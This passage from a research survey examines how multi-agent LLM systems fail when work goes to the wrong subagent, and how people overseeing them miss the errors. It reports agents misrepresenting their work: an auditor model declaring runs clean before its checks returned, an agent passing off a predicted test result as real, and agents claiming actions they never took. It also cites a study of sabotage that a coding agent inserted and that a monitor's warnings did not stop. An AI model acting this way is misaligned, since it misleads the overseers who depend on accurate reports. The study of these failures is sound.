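The links helped a judging model recognise types of error. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the F1 score rose from 33.5 to 42.1 on general assistant tasks and from 26.7 to 39.0 on coding tasks. But its accuracy at naming both the type and location of an error reached only 15.3% on the general tasks and 2.0% on the coding tasks. Hou and colleagues built the links from all the labelled runs, including those used for scoring. When they held some runs back, the F1 score still rose in all four tests, by 1.9 to 12.4 points.

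Their repair test kept all tool outputs fixed, which limits what it can show about competence mismatches. If the orchestrator had sent the leave question to HR, the benefit would have come from a different tool output, the text of the handbook, so the test could not have detected it.

### The subagent that erred or the orchestrator that chose it

The finance subagent gave the wrong answer, but the orchestrator chose it for the task and accepted its report, so which agent is blamed depends on the rule used to attribute the error.

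Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the orchestrator's choice of finance, since sending the question to HR would probably have saved the run and no earlier correction would have. TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent whose job was to check could still have caught an error, Chen, Wang and colleagues hold that agent responsible for missing it. Under this rule, if the orchestrator's job included checking reports, the decisive step is its acceptance of the report. Otherwise, the subagent's answer may be decisive. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of the failures, but that share would probably change under another rule.

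An investigator can learn more by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the task.

| What changes in the rerun | What frequent success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The failure was partly bad luck |
| HR receives the task instead of finance | The orchestrator had a better choice |
| Finance receives access to the handbook | The subagent lacked information |
| Finance uses a stronger model, still without the handbook | The model was the weak point |
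| The orchestrator writes a clearer brief | The brief was at fault |

Each version needs several runs, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If HR is right 95% of the time and finance 30%, ten runs of each will usually reveal the difference. If the rates are 70% and 50%, the investigator will need about 90 runs of each. The documents and websites must also be the same as they were during the failed run.

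Even a clear result would not show that the orchestrator chose unreasonably. It may have followed a description that was wrong about finance's ability to answer questions about leave, in which case the description needs correcting. One failure also can't show that a routing rule is bad. In the earlier payroll example, finance was a sensible choice for questions about monthly totals, although it usually failed on the few that depended on the handbook. To judge the rule, the investigator would have to rerun a sample of payroll questions with both subagents, including some that finance had answered correctly.

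TraceElephant includes working copies of its systems, which could support such a comparison, but its published tests mainly rerun single steps. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a web research benchmark on which they mixed strong and weak models. In all three model families, centralised teams did better with strong subagents than with a strong orchestrator. On that kind of task, replacing a weak subagent may help more than improving the orchestrator.

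### An agent that audits the record

Ma and colleagues also built an auditing agent to find failures in their simulated companies. It received the messages, tool calls and results from a run, along with the company's policies and other documents, but was not told what the researchers expected to go wrong. They tested it on 100 runs, 44 of which contained the failure that the company was designed to test.

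The auditor, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, found all 44 planted failures. It had to report each finding in a fixed format, stating where the failure arose, how it spread and what harm it did, with exact quotations from numbered steps. A program could trace every citation to the record in 80 of its 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model received only a short request for a free-text report.

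The free-text auditor also flagged all 44 planted failures, so the fixed format made findings easier to check without improving detection. The format may not be the only reason the citations were traceable, because the free-text auditor also lacked the inspection tools and the automatic check before submission. Someone still has to judge whether a matched quotation supports the diagnosis.

The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. Many of these problems were probably real. The 33 runs included all 16 contract reviews without a planted failure, where the summary form had no place for the reviewer's identity. A second model reviewed the auditor's 37 findings on the unplanted runs and judged them all supported. But nobody had independently labelled every problem in those runs, so the auditor's false-alarm rate is unknown. The auditor flagged all 20 contract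 reviews, so its flags could not distinguish those with planted failures from the rest.

In another test, the auditor examined 100 records from MAST, a public collection of failures in other systems, and reported 29 problems. In one case, an agent couldn't run a test because a software library was missing, and passed on the output it predicted instead. The planning agent treated the prediction as a real result and declared the code verified.

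The contract repair was one of five that Ma and colleagues based on the auditor's findings. Across all five retests, the targeted failures occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all false statements to customers about the discount. This supports the diagnoses, but Ma and colleagues did not rerun the unrepaired companies for comparison, and the retests used only one model, which had already done better than most in one of the companies before the repair.

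Each audit also took about seven minutes and 300,000 input tokens on average, so a company might reserve audits for known failures and a sample of other runs. The choice of model matters too, because with the same tools and format, DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44 planted failures and Kimi K2.6 found 41, but Grok 4.20 found only 18. Grok's logs showed that it had started inspection commands and then declared runs free of problems before the output arrived.

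## What records of multi-agent failures show

Ma and colleagues tested their auditor mainly on failures they had built into simulated companies. None of the main collections of failures from other systems can show how often competence mismatches occur when nobody plants them. Most have no category for giving a task to the wrong agent, and those that rely on people's reports miss the confident wrong results that nobody noticed.

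### MAST

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorts the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. To build the taxonomy, experts read about 150 records without a fixed list of failure types and sorted the problems they found into 14 types. These fall into three groups: faults in the system's design (44.2% of the labelled failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and faults in checking the work (23.5%). A language model then applied the labels to the larger collection.

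To measure how well annotators agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because most failure types are absent from most records. Two annotators who each mark a type as present in a random 10% of records will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. Kappa was 0.88 among the experts and 0.77 between the language model and the experts. Both values are high, but they show only that the annotators applied the definitions consistently. Because there was no type for misrouting, the annotators could consistently label it as another type.

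None of MAST's 14 failure types covers a task going to the wrong agent. According to *MAD*, the page that publishes the records, each record contains the system, the model, the task, the full log and a yes or no for each failure type. The records have no field for which agent should have done the work, so anyone counting misrouted tasks would have to work that out from the logs.

Some of the systems also had little opportunity to misroute work. ChatDev, for example, passes software projects through agents with roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester in a set order, and no orchestrator chooses between specialists with different access.

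The models were mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the shares may not hold for current systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST's labels to newer models. An agent approved faulty output in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Poor checking was therefore still common in those newer models, though some runs succeeded despite it.

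### One mismatch under several labels

In the invented example, the finance subagent could not open the handbook, answered "12 weeks" anyway, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. An annotator using MAST could label this failure in at least six ways.

| What the annotator focuses on | MAST type | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finance answered a question outside its job | Disobey role specification | 1.5% |
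| Finance did not ask for the missing document | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Finance noted the denied request in its reasoning, then gave a figure as fact | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% |
| Finance left the denied request out of its report | Information withholding | 0.8% |
| The orchestrator accepted the report without checking it | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| The orchestrator checked the number against its own memory and approved it | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

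These six types make up about 40% of the labelled failures, but the share that were competence mismatches could be lower or higher. Agents withhold information and approve bad work for many other reasons, and some mismatches may be labelled as another type, such as task derailment. One run can also receive several labels, so a single mismatch can add to several counts.

The role violation type would probably miss most cases of misrouting, though it sounds like the closest match, because a finance subagent that answers a question outside finance has arguably done what its orchestrator told it to do. As with failure attribution, the label depends on which agent's mistake the annotator considers decisive.

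*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which a chain of agents settled on a confident probability although the earlier stages had produced little evidence of substance. The paper classifies this as inadequate output checking, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why the early evidence was so thin. The first agents may have lacked a source, a tool or the skill to use one, and each of those problems would need a different fix.

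*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy that covers more of the problem than MAST does. It concerns teams whose agents each have private information, whereas the agents in MAST's systems share an orchestrator and a workspace. Two of its failure types, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. Both belong to the stage where agents find one another and delegate work.

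The shares also depend on which runs the researchers included. In an earlier version of MAST, based on just over 200 records, misalignment between agents accounted for 36.9% of failures, compared with 32.3% in the later version.

### Problems that developers reported

Open-source projects keep public lists of reported problems, called issues. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues gathered 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, for *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern agents working together. A researcher read those and kept 944.

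Their classification does have a type for misrouting, the "agent selection issue", in which a system fails to identify the most appropriate specialised agent and assign the task to it. It accounts for at most 40 of the 944 issues (4.2%), because it ranks below two other types in its category: handoff problems, with 62 issues, and errors in the order of execution, with 40. The remaining eight types, including this one, share about 106 issues, an average of 13 each, so the actual share may be closer to 1% than to 4%.

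Not all of these issues involve the wrong specialist doing the work. Rehman and colleagues give the example of a CrewAI user who complained that the manager agent did not seem to delegate a query at all. Another type, "task allocation failure", has seven issues. In its example, AutoGen sometimes failed to call an agent that retrieves documents. Users can more easily notice that an agent never ran than that the wrong agent gave a fluent answer.

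The "correctness issue" type covers wrong answers and contains 20 issues. One came from a user whose agents returned incorrect stock prices. This type could include competence mismatches, but the count doesn't separate them from errors caused by faulty code or bad reasoning.

A report about a framework called PraisonAI shows how a failure involving missing information can be classified under another category. The agents were supposed to work on a particular web domain but kept using example.com. The domain had not passed from the agents' memory to their tools, so the tools used a default value in the code. As with the finance subagent's "12 weeks", a standard value replaced the missing information. Rehman and colleagues classify the problem as context loss and its cause as an integration problem. Example.com is an obvious placeholder, which probably helped the user notice the error, and a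 more believable domain might have gone unreported.

The 944 issues are probably far from complete. In a trial on 500 issues, two researchers judged 102 relevant. The language model selected 110, and its selections differed from theirs on 48 issues, so it missed 20 of the 102. In the full collection, a person reviewed only the issues the model had selected. The final share of relevant issues was 4%, compared with 20% in the trial, so the later filtering was probably much stricter.

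Developers are also unlikely to report a competence mismatch on a framework's issue list, because they write there when they suspect a fault in the framework. If a company's finance subagent can't open a handbook, the company has little reason to tell AutoGen's maintainers.

### Failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams whose agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and try to agree. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and coding, using open models of 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Of the 3,543 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 had more than one round of debate. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each of these multi-round failures and proposed labels, which the researchers organised into six groups.

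To check the automatic labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels matched the agreed human labels well, with F1 scores of 0.91 for the six groups and 0.84 for the detailed types.

Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the failed debates, and there were failures in how they reached agreement in 83.4%. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. A comparison with 500 successful debates, which a model labelled without knowing the outcome, is more useful.

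| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Errors in using evidence were equally common in both groups, but an experiment in the same study suggests that access to evidence affects how often agents fail. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. None of the other changes had as large an effect. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did giving the agents explicit roles.

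Without retrieval, every agent on the team lacked information needed to answer the questions, so choosing a different agent from the team could not have fixed the competence mismatch. The labels described how the agents used evidence and reached agreement, so they missed much of the harm caused by missing evidence. The experiment revealed this harm because it changed only the agents' access to retrieval. Pitre and colleagues also found that teams that agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely as comparable teams to ignore a tool's result.

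These debates can't show how often misrouting occurs, because every agent works on the same question.

### Complaints from users

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied user complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used GPT-5.1 to look for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 types of failure. The most common, with 1,017 reports (15.4%), is an agent that keeps running without making progress. The following types are closest to competence mismatch.

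| MANDATE type | What the agent did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution misrepresentation | Reported actions it had not taken | 679 | 10.3% |
| Confidence miscalibration | Expressed more certainty than it had grounds for | 237 | 3.6% |
| Tooling misrepresentation | Misstated what tools it had | 204 | 3.1% |
| Reference misrepresentation | Cited a source that said something else | 52 | 0.8% |
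| Unsanctioned delegation | Started needless subagents or gave them too much access | 42 | 0.6% |

None of these categories exactly matches the finance subagent's case. Unsanctioned delegation concerns subagents with too much access, while the finance subagent had too little. Tooling misrepresentation includes agents that understate their abilities, such as one that said it couldn't send email although it was connected to Gmail.

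Mittal and colleagues excluded "pure capability limitations", such as failing to solve a coding problem, because they wanted to study how agents conduct themselves. The choice makes sense, but it removes many of the cases that matter here. A post complaining that an agent got a leave question wrong would probably not count unless the user had discovered that the agent falsely claimed to have read the handbook.

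On a test set of 95 posts, the classifier's labels were right 95% of the time, but it found only 66% of the failures that human annotators identified. Even 66% may be too high, because the researchers chose 70 of the 95 posts from those in which the classifier had already found something.

The number of Reddit reports about a type of failure is also a poor guide to how many users have experienced it. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them in software engineering or research. Each read short scenarios about five of the types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Of the 17 people asked about unjustified confidence, 13 had experienced it, though it made up only 3.6% of the Reddit reports. Across all 23 types, the rank correlation between Reddit reports and survey experience was 0.03, which is effectively zero.

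Asking people to recall failures before showing them any scenarios worked no better. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of 16 people later recognised it from a scenario.

Only 14 to 17 people in the survey rated each type of failure, so the 95% interval for unjustified confidence runs from about 53% to 90%. Respondents also reported only whether they had ever seen a failure, so someone who had seen one overconfident answer in a thousand tasks counted the same as someone who saw one every day.

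### Why silent errors go uncounted

Each kind of source captures a different part of the problem.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run records with a known answer (Cemri and colleagues, Pitre and colleagues) | Wrong results that nobody noticed during the run | Tasks that reached the wrong agent but ended well, and missing access that left no trace |
| Issue lists (Rehman and colleagues) | Faults that developers noticed and blamed on the software | Believable wrong answers, and faults in one company's own set-up |
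| User posts (Mittal and colleagues) | Behaviour that annoyed or surprised people | Errors that users did not discover or did not think worth a post |
| Survey with scenarios (Mittal and colleagues) | Failures that people recognise once they see an example | Errors they never discovered, and how often each failure happens |

A failure appears in an issue list or a forum only if someone notices and reports it. Suppose a system crashes 100 times in a month and returns 100 confident wrong results. Users notice 95 of the crashes but only five of the wrong results, and they report one in five of the problems they notice. The public record will then contain 19 crashes and one wrong result, so crashes will make up 95% of the recorded failures but only half of the actual ones.

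The survey provides some support for this pattern. Respondents were more likely to have experienced the types of failure that were rated easy to notice (rank correlation 0.46). Experience may partly explain those ratings, since respondents who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice. Respondents also tended to rate more serious types as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). For example, they considered reports of actions that an agent never took both serious and hard to notice. Public reports may therefore undercount some of the most harmful failures.

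Run records avoid this problem when researchers know the right answer, but even perfect labels on failed runs would not show how often competence mismatches cause failures in general. If mismatches caused 5% of failures, they would spoil 0.5% of all tasks for a system that fails on 10% of its tasks and 2% for one that fails on 40%. The measured rate also depends on which tasks and systems researchers choose. A benchmark built around one shared model, for example, will contain few mismatches of access. Issue lists and forums don't record how many delegated tasks succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

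Ma and colleagues knew in advance which reviewer in the contract test was competent, so they could count every wrong choice. The resulting rate of 62.1% applies only to that test.

### Cases from deployed systems

A well-documented case of a company accepting the wrong specialist's answer would show which subagent received the task, what it could access, whether a better subagent was available, what the orchestrator did with the subagent's report, and what the right answer was. None of the cases quoted in these studies shows all of this. The CrewAI and AutoGen reports describe agents that did not run when they should have. The report about stock prices shows that the answer was wrong, but not that another agent would have got it right.

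Catalogues of incidents in working systems can have the same bias towards visible failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one with 63 incidents, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These failures show up in the cost or running time. If the finance subagent answers the leave question wrongly, both are normal, so neither reveals the error.

Records of failures are more useful when they include which agent should have received each task. In many tasks in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work divided among specialised agents, the instructions name the colleague who should receive the work. The records can therefore show that an agent never handed the task over, or that it asked a colleague to publish an article without including the text. A company could do something similar with a sample of its own tasks. Someone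 who knows what each subagent has access to would decide which one should have received each task, before seeing which one did it or what it returned.

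## What people notice when they rely on delegated work

Someone who knows what each subagent can access can check a company's tasks for misrouting, but the person who receives an answer usually doesn't have that information. The employee who asked about parental leave sees "12 weeks" but not which subagent supplied the number, what that subagent had access to, or whether anyone checked the answer. If the orchestrator combines the number with correct facts from other subagents, such as the employee's start date and salary, the whole answer may seem well informed.

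What a person could notice depends on their position.

| Person | What they normally see | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who doesn't know the policy | The merged answer | A conflict with something they read or hear elsewhere |
| HR manager who reviews answers | The merged answer, sometimes with sources | Their own knowledge, or a look at the handbook |
| Operator who watches many agents | Task status, running time and cost | Almost nothing, because the task finished quickly and normally |

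Most experiments on reliance used a single model or agent, so they apply to delegated work only by analogy. The few that involved several agents did not test whether people notice when the wrong agent did the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

### People who can't judge the answer themselves

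In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. Each person judged 40 academic or trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the academic questions.

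Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". An orchestrator that expands a one-line report into a full paragraph could therefore make a guess more convincing.

The phrases strongly affected people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when that probability was low. People's confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their answers to the academic questions were no more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across the experiments with academic questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33%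 of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. Similarly, an employee who learns to doubt "12 weeks" still has to find someone who knows the policy.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from a small model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words with the most uncertainty.

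Shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People opened a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. No format improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%. The model's scores were often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more. But the drop in checking suggests that some people relied on the scores instead of looking at a source.

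### Expert reviewers

An expert can notice errors that a layperson can't, but may still defer to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. In the contract test, a lawyer who overlooked the data clause because the reviewer's summary didn't mention it would be making an error of omission.

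Estimates of how strongly automation bias affects experts vary. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no sign of the bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Much of the stronger evidence came from paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

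In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, an AI agent that searches medical literature, along with its sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

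The physicians' use of the advice depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support it.

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting supported answers was sensible on average, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and 66% of the others. But physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. Physicians also rejected most of the right answers that seemed unsupported. The groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad sources at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. CORA is a single agent, but an HR subagent that quotes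 an outdated handbook would give an expert the same kind of misleading support.

Skilled reviewers can also miss errors when nothing looks wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with one coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could run their own tests, read the code and question the agent, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

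Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Confidence was a poor warning sign, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

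An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the overall fix rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%), so this is only a hint that alertness fades.

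### People supervising several tasks or agents

An operator has less time for each result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise three tasks at once on Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web and runs code. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the system couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, much as the finance subagent supplied "12 weeks". Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the right answer.

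The participants could read a full account of the system's actions, but many found it long and repetitive. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who approved wrong answers often said the process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process can contain a wrong step, and a summary makes that step harder to see. The researchers did not vary which agent did the work, so neither study shows whether people would notice that a task had gone to the wrong agent.

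*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen developers who were supervising several coding agents. They worked on two small software projects, one with their usual tools and one with a dashboard that tracked the agents and showed which needed attention. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran an average of 3.3 agents at the busiest point, up from 2.3. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

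The developers in this experiment used several agents, but they assigned the tasks themselves, had no merged answer to judge, and did not have to review the code. The results show that a dashboard can help people keep more agents working, but not that it helps people catch more errors. If the error rate stays the same, 63% more finished tasks will also mean 63% more wrong results to find.

### When approval becomes a formality

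In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this gap between output and checking eventually leaves nobody responsible for the work. They note that the orchestrator can confirm that a process finished without confirming that its output is right. In their example, a program treats a task as complete when the agent writes "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open, and at least two confirmations have arrived. A subagent that guessed "12 weeks" could satisfy all three conditions.

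A person then has to approve the result. Approval can reflect real understanding as long as no more decisions need it each day than the person can properly understand and check. When there are far more, the person has to rely on signals such as a row of passed tests. The approval looks the same in the company's records, but the approver no longer knows whether the result is right. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect although nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

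The paper also argues that adding automated checks makes the problem worse. More passed checks give a busy reviewer more reasons to approve the work without opening it, and reviewers gradually lose the habit of inspecting it. Better tools or training can raise *H*, but *H* can't keep up with *G* if *G* has no limit. The paper contains no measurements, and its examples are schematic. Other research supports some steps of the argument better than others.

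| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Orchestrators confirm completion, not correctness | True of the paper's example, but some real systems, such as Reboot, require tests and a review |
| Agents produce work faster than people can check it | Measurements that Long and colleagues cite put coding agents' output at six to nine times average reading speed |
| People approve things they have not understood | Partly measured, mostly for permission to run commands |
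| Above some ratio of *G* to *H*, checking suddenly stops working | Argument only |
| More automated checks lead people to inspect less | Argument only |

The best measurements of routine approval come from Claude Code, which has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software vendor Hyrax. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

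Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. The company published the comparison when it made automatic approval the default for most plans, so it had an interest in the result. The test also concerned whether a command was safe to run, not whether a subagent's answer was true. Users don't approve everything by reflex, however. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may read these plans more carefully because plans come up less often and matter more.

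These results suggest that poor checking has causes other than overwork. People missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study worked with one agent on one task at a time and still missed most silent defects. Everyone in that study saw the automatic checks pass, so the study can't show whether the checks made people less careful. Even if they did, the checks could still be worthwhile if they caught more errors than they caused reviewers to miss.

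Checking can still be useful when *G* exceeds *H*, because a reviewer can choose which results to check. Suppose an HR expert has time to check only 100 of the 1,000 leave answers in the invented example, 115 of which are wrong. A random selection would contain 11 or 12 wrong answers on average. If the expert instead checks the 100 answers from finance, they would catch 70 wrong answers, about 61% of all the errors.

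Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the expert still can't take responsibility for the other 900 answers, 45 of which are wrong. That is correct if the company records a personal approval for each one. They propose producing less, making someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or letting the system act on its own and holding the organisation liable. Checking selected answers fits the second approach, since a manager can be responsible for an error rate without having read every answer.

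### Showing people more about the work

An interface could give the employee a more informative answer: "12 weeks, unconfirmed. The finance subagent supplied this figure and can't open the staff handbook. Nobody has checked it." Each part of this message could help but also has a drawback.

Naming a subagent can increase trust without increasing competence. *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) compared a system of several named agents, each with a professional profile, with a simpler baseline. On one of its three questions about trust and social presence, users gave the named agents an average rating of 3.33, against 1.42 for the baseline. The two systems differed in other ways, but participants' comments suggested that the profiles played an important part. One said the conversations felt closer to "consulting with real experts".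 These results concern users' trust, not their detection of errors.

The name "finance specialist" could therefore make the wrong answer more believable. A list of what the subagent could open would be more useful, because an employee can understand that an answer about the handbook should come from a subagent that can read it. The surrounding software should supply this list, since a subagent could misreport its own access. None of the experiments above tested such a list.

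Evidence beside a claim helps most when people can check it quickly. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Other explanations can increase over-reliance. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that showing sources raised trust in factual and technical answers more than any other kind of explanation they tested, but trust did not always match the answer's quality. A link to the right page of the current handbook would make the leave answer easy to check, while a bare citation might only make it look more reliable.

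Even carefully organised evidence may not help people find more errors. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged eight finished answers, half with this interface and half with the ordinary record.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
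| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The effect was small on accuracy (Hedges' *g*, a standardised difference, of 0.18) but large on misplaced confidence (0.85). The reported averages imply that people approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The study had too few participants to rule out a useful improvement. The interface gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong, which may have been part of the problem. A tick should therefore come from a separate check, and an unchecked requirement should look different from one that has passed.

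If almost every answer carries a warning about unchecked parts, people will learn to ignore the warnings, and even a rare warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The warnings helped some developers, but blocking the code until someone reviewed it would have protected more of them.

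Warnings can also make people reject good work. The physicians who saw no supporting source turned down 33 of 50 correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes. A warning on every leave answer from finance would also cover its 30 correct ones. Discarding those would be a small loss if HR could quickly replace them, but a larger one if employees had nobody else to ask.

Feedback on past mistakes might make people more careful without a warning on every answer. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although some of that improvement may have come from practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes further measures for people who oversee agents, including deliberate pauses, job rotation, and training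 to recognise fatigue. The paper bases these proposals on earlier research on automation and does not test them.

Sending a case to an expert works only if the expert judges it independently. The expert can decide before seeing the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as one way to reduce over-reliance. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the physicians who gave up right answers had recorded them before seeing CORA's. It also means paying an expert to redo the task, so the company might reserve it for contracts whose first reviewer couldn't open the relevant policies, plus a few random ones to find out how often the right reviewer makes mistakes.

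The expert also needs an easy way to correct the result. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If an HR manager can approve "12 weeks" with one click but has to fill in a form to change it to 16, some wrong answers will probably get through even when the manager doubts them.

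## Preventing mismatches by measuring competence and reducing handoffs

Most of the checks described so far begin after a subagent has returned a wrong result. A company can also act earlier, either by measuring what each subagent can do and assigning work accordingly, or by merging subagents so that they hand off fewer tasks.

### What an agent card leaves out

When agents from different developers work together, each usually publishes a description of its skills. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, this description is an agent card. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) has similar descriptions for tools. Both specify how to send a request and what kind of output to expect. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that neither has a field for the success rate, the conditions under which it drops, the evidence behind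 the claim or when that evidence expires.

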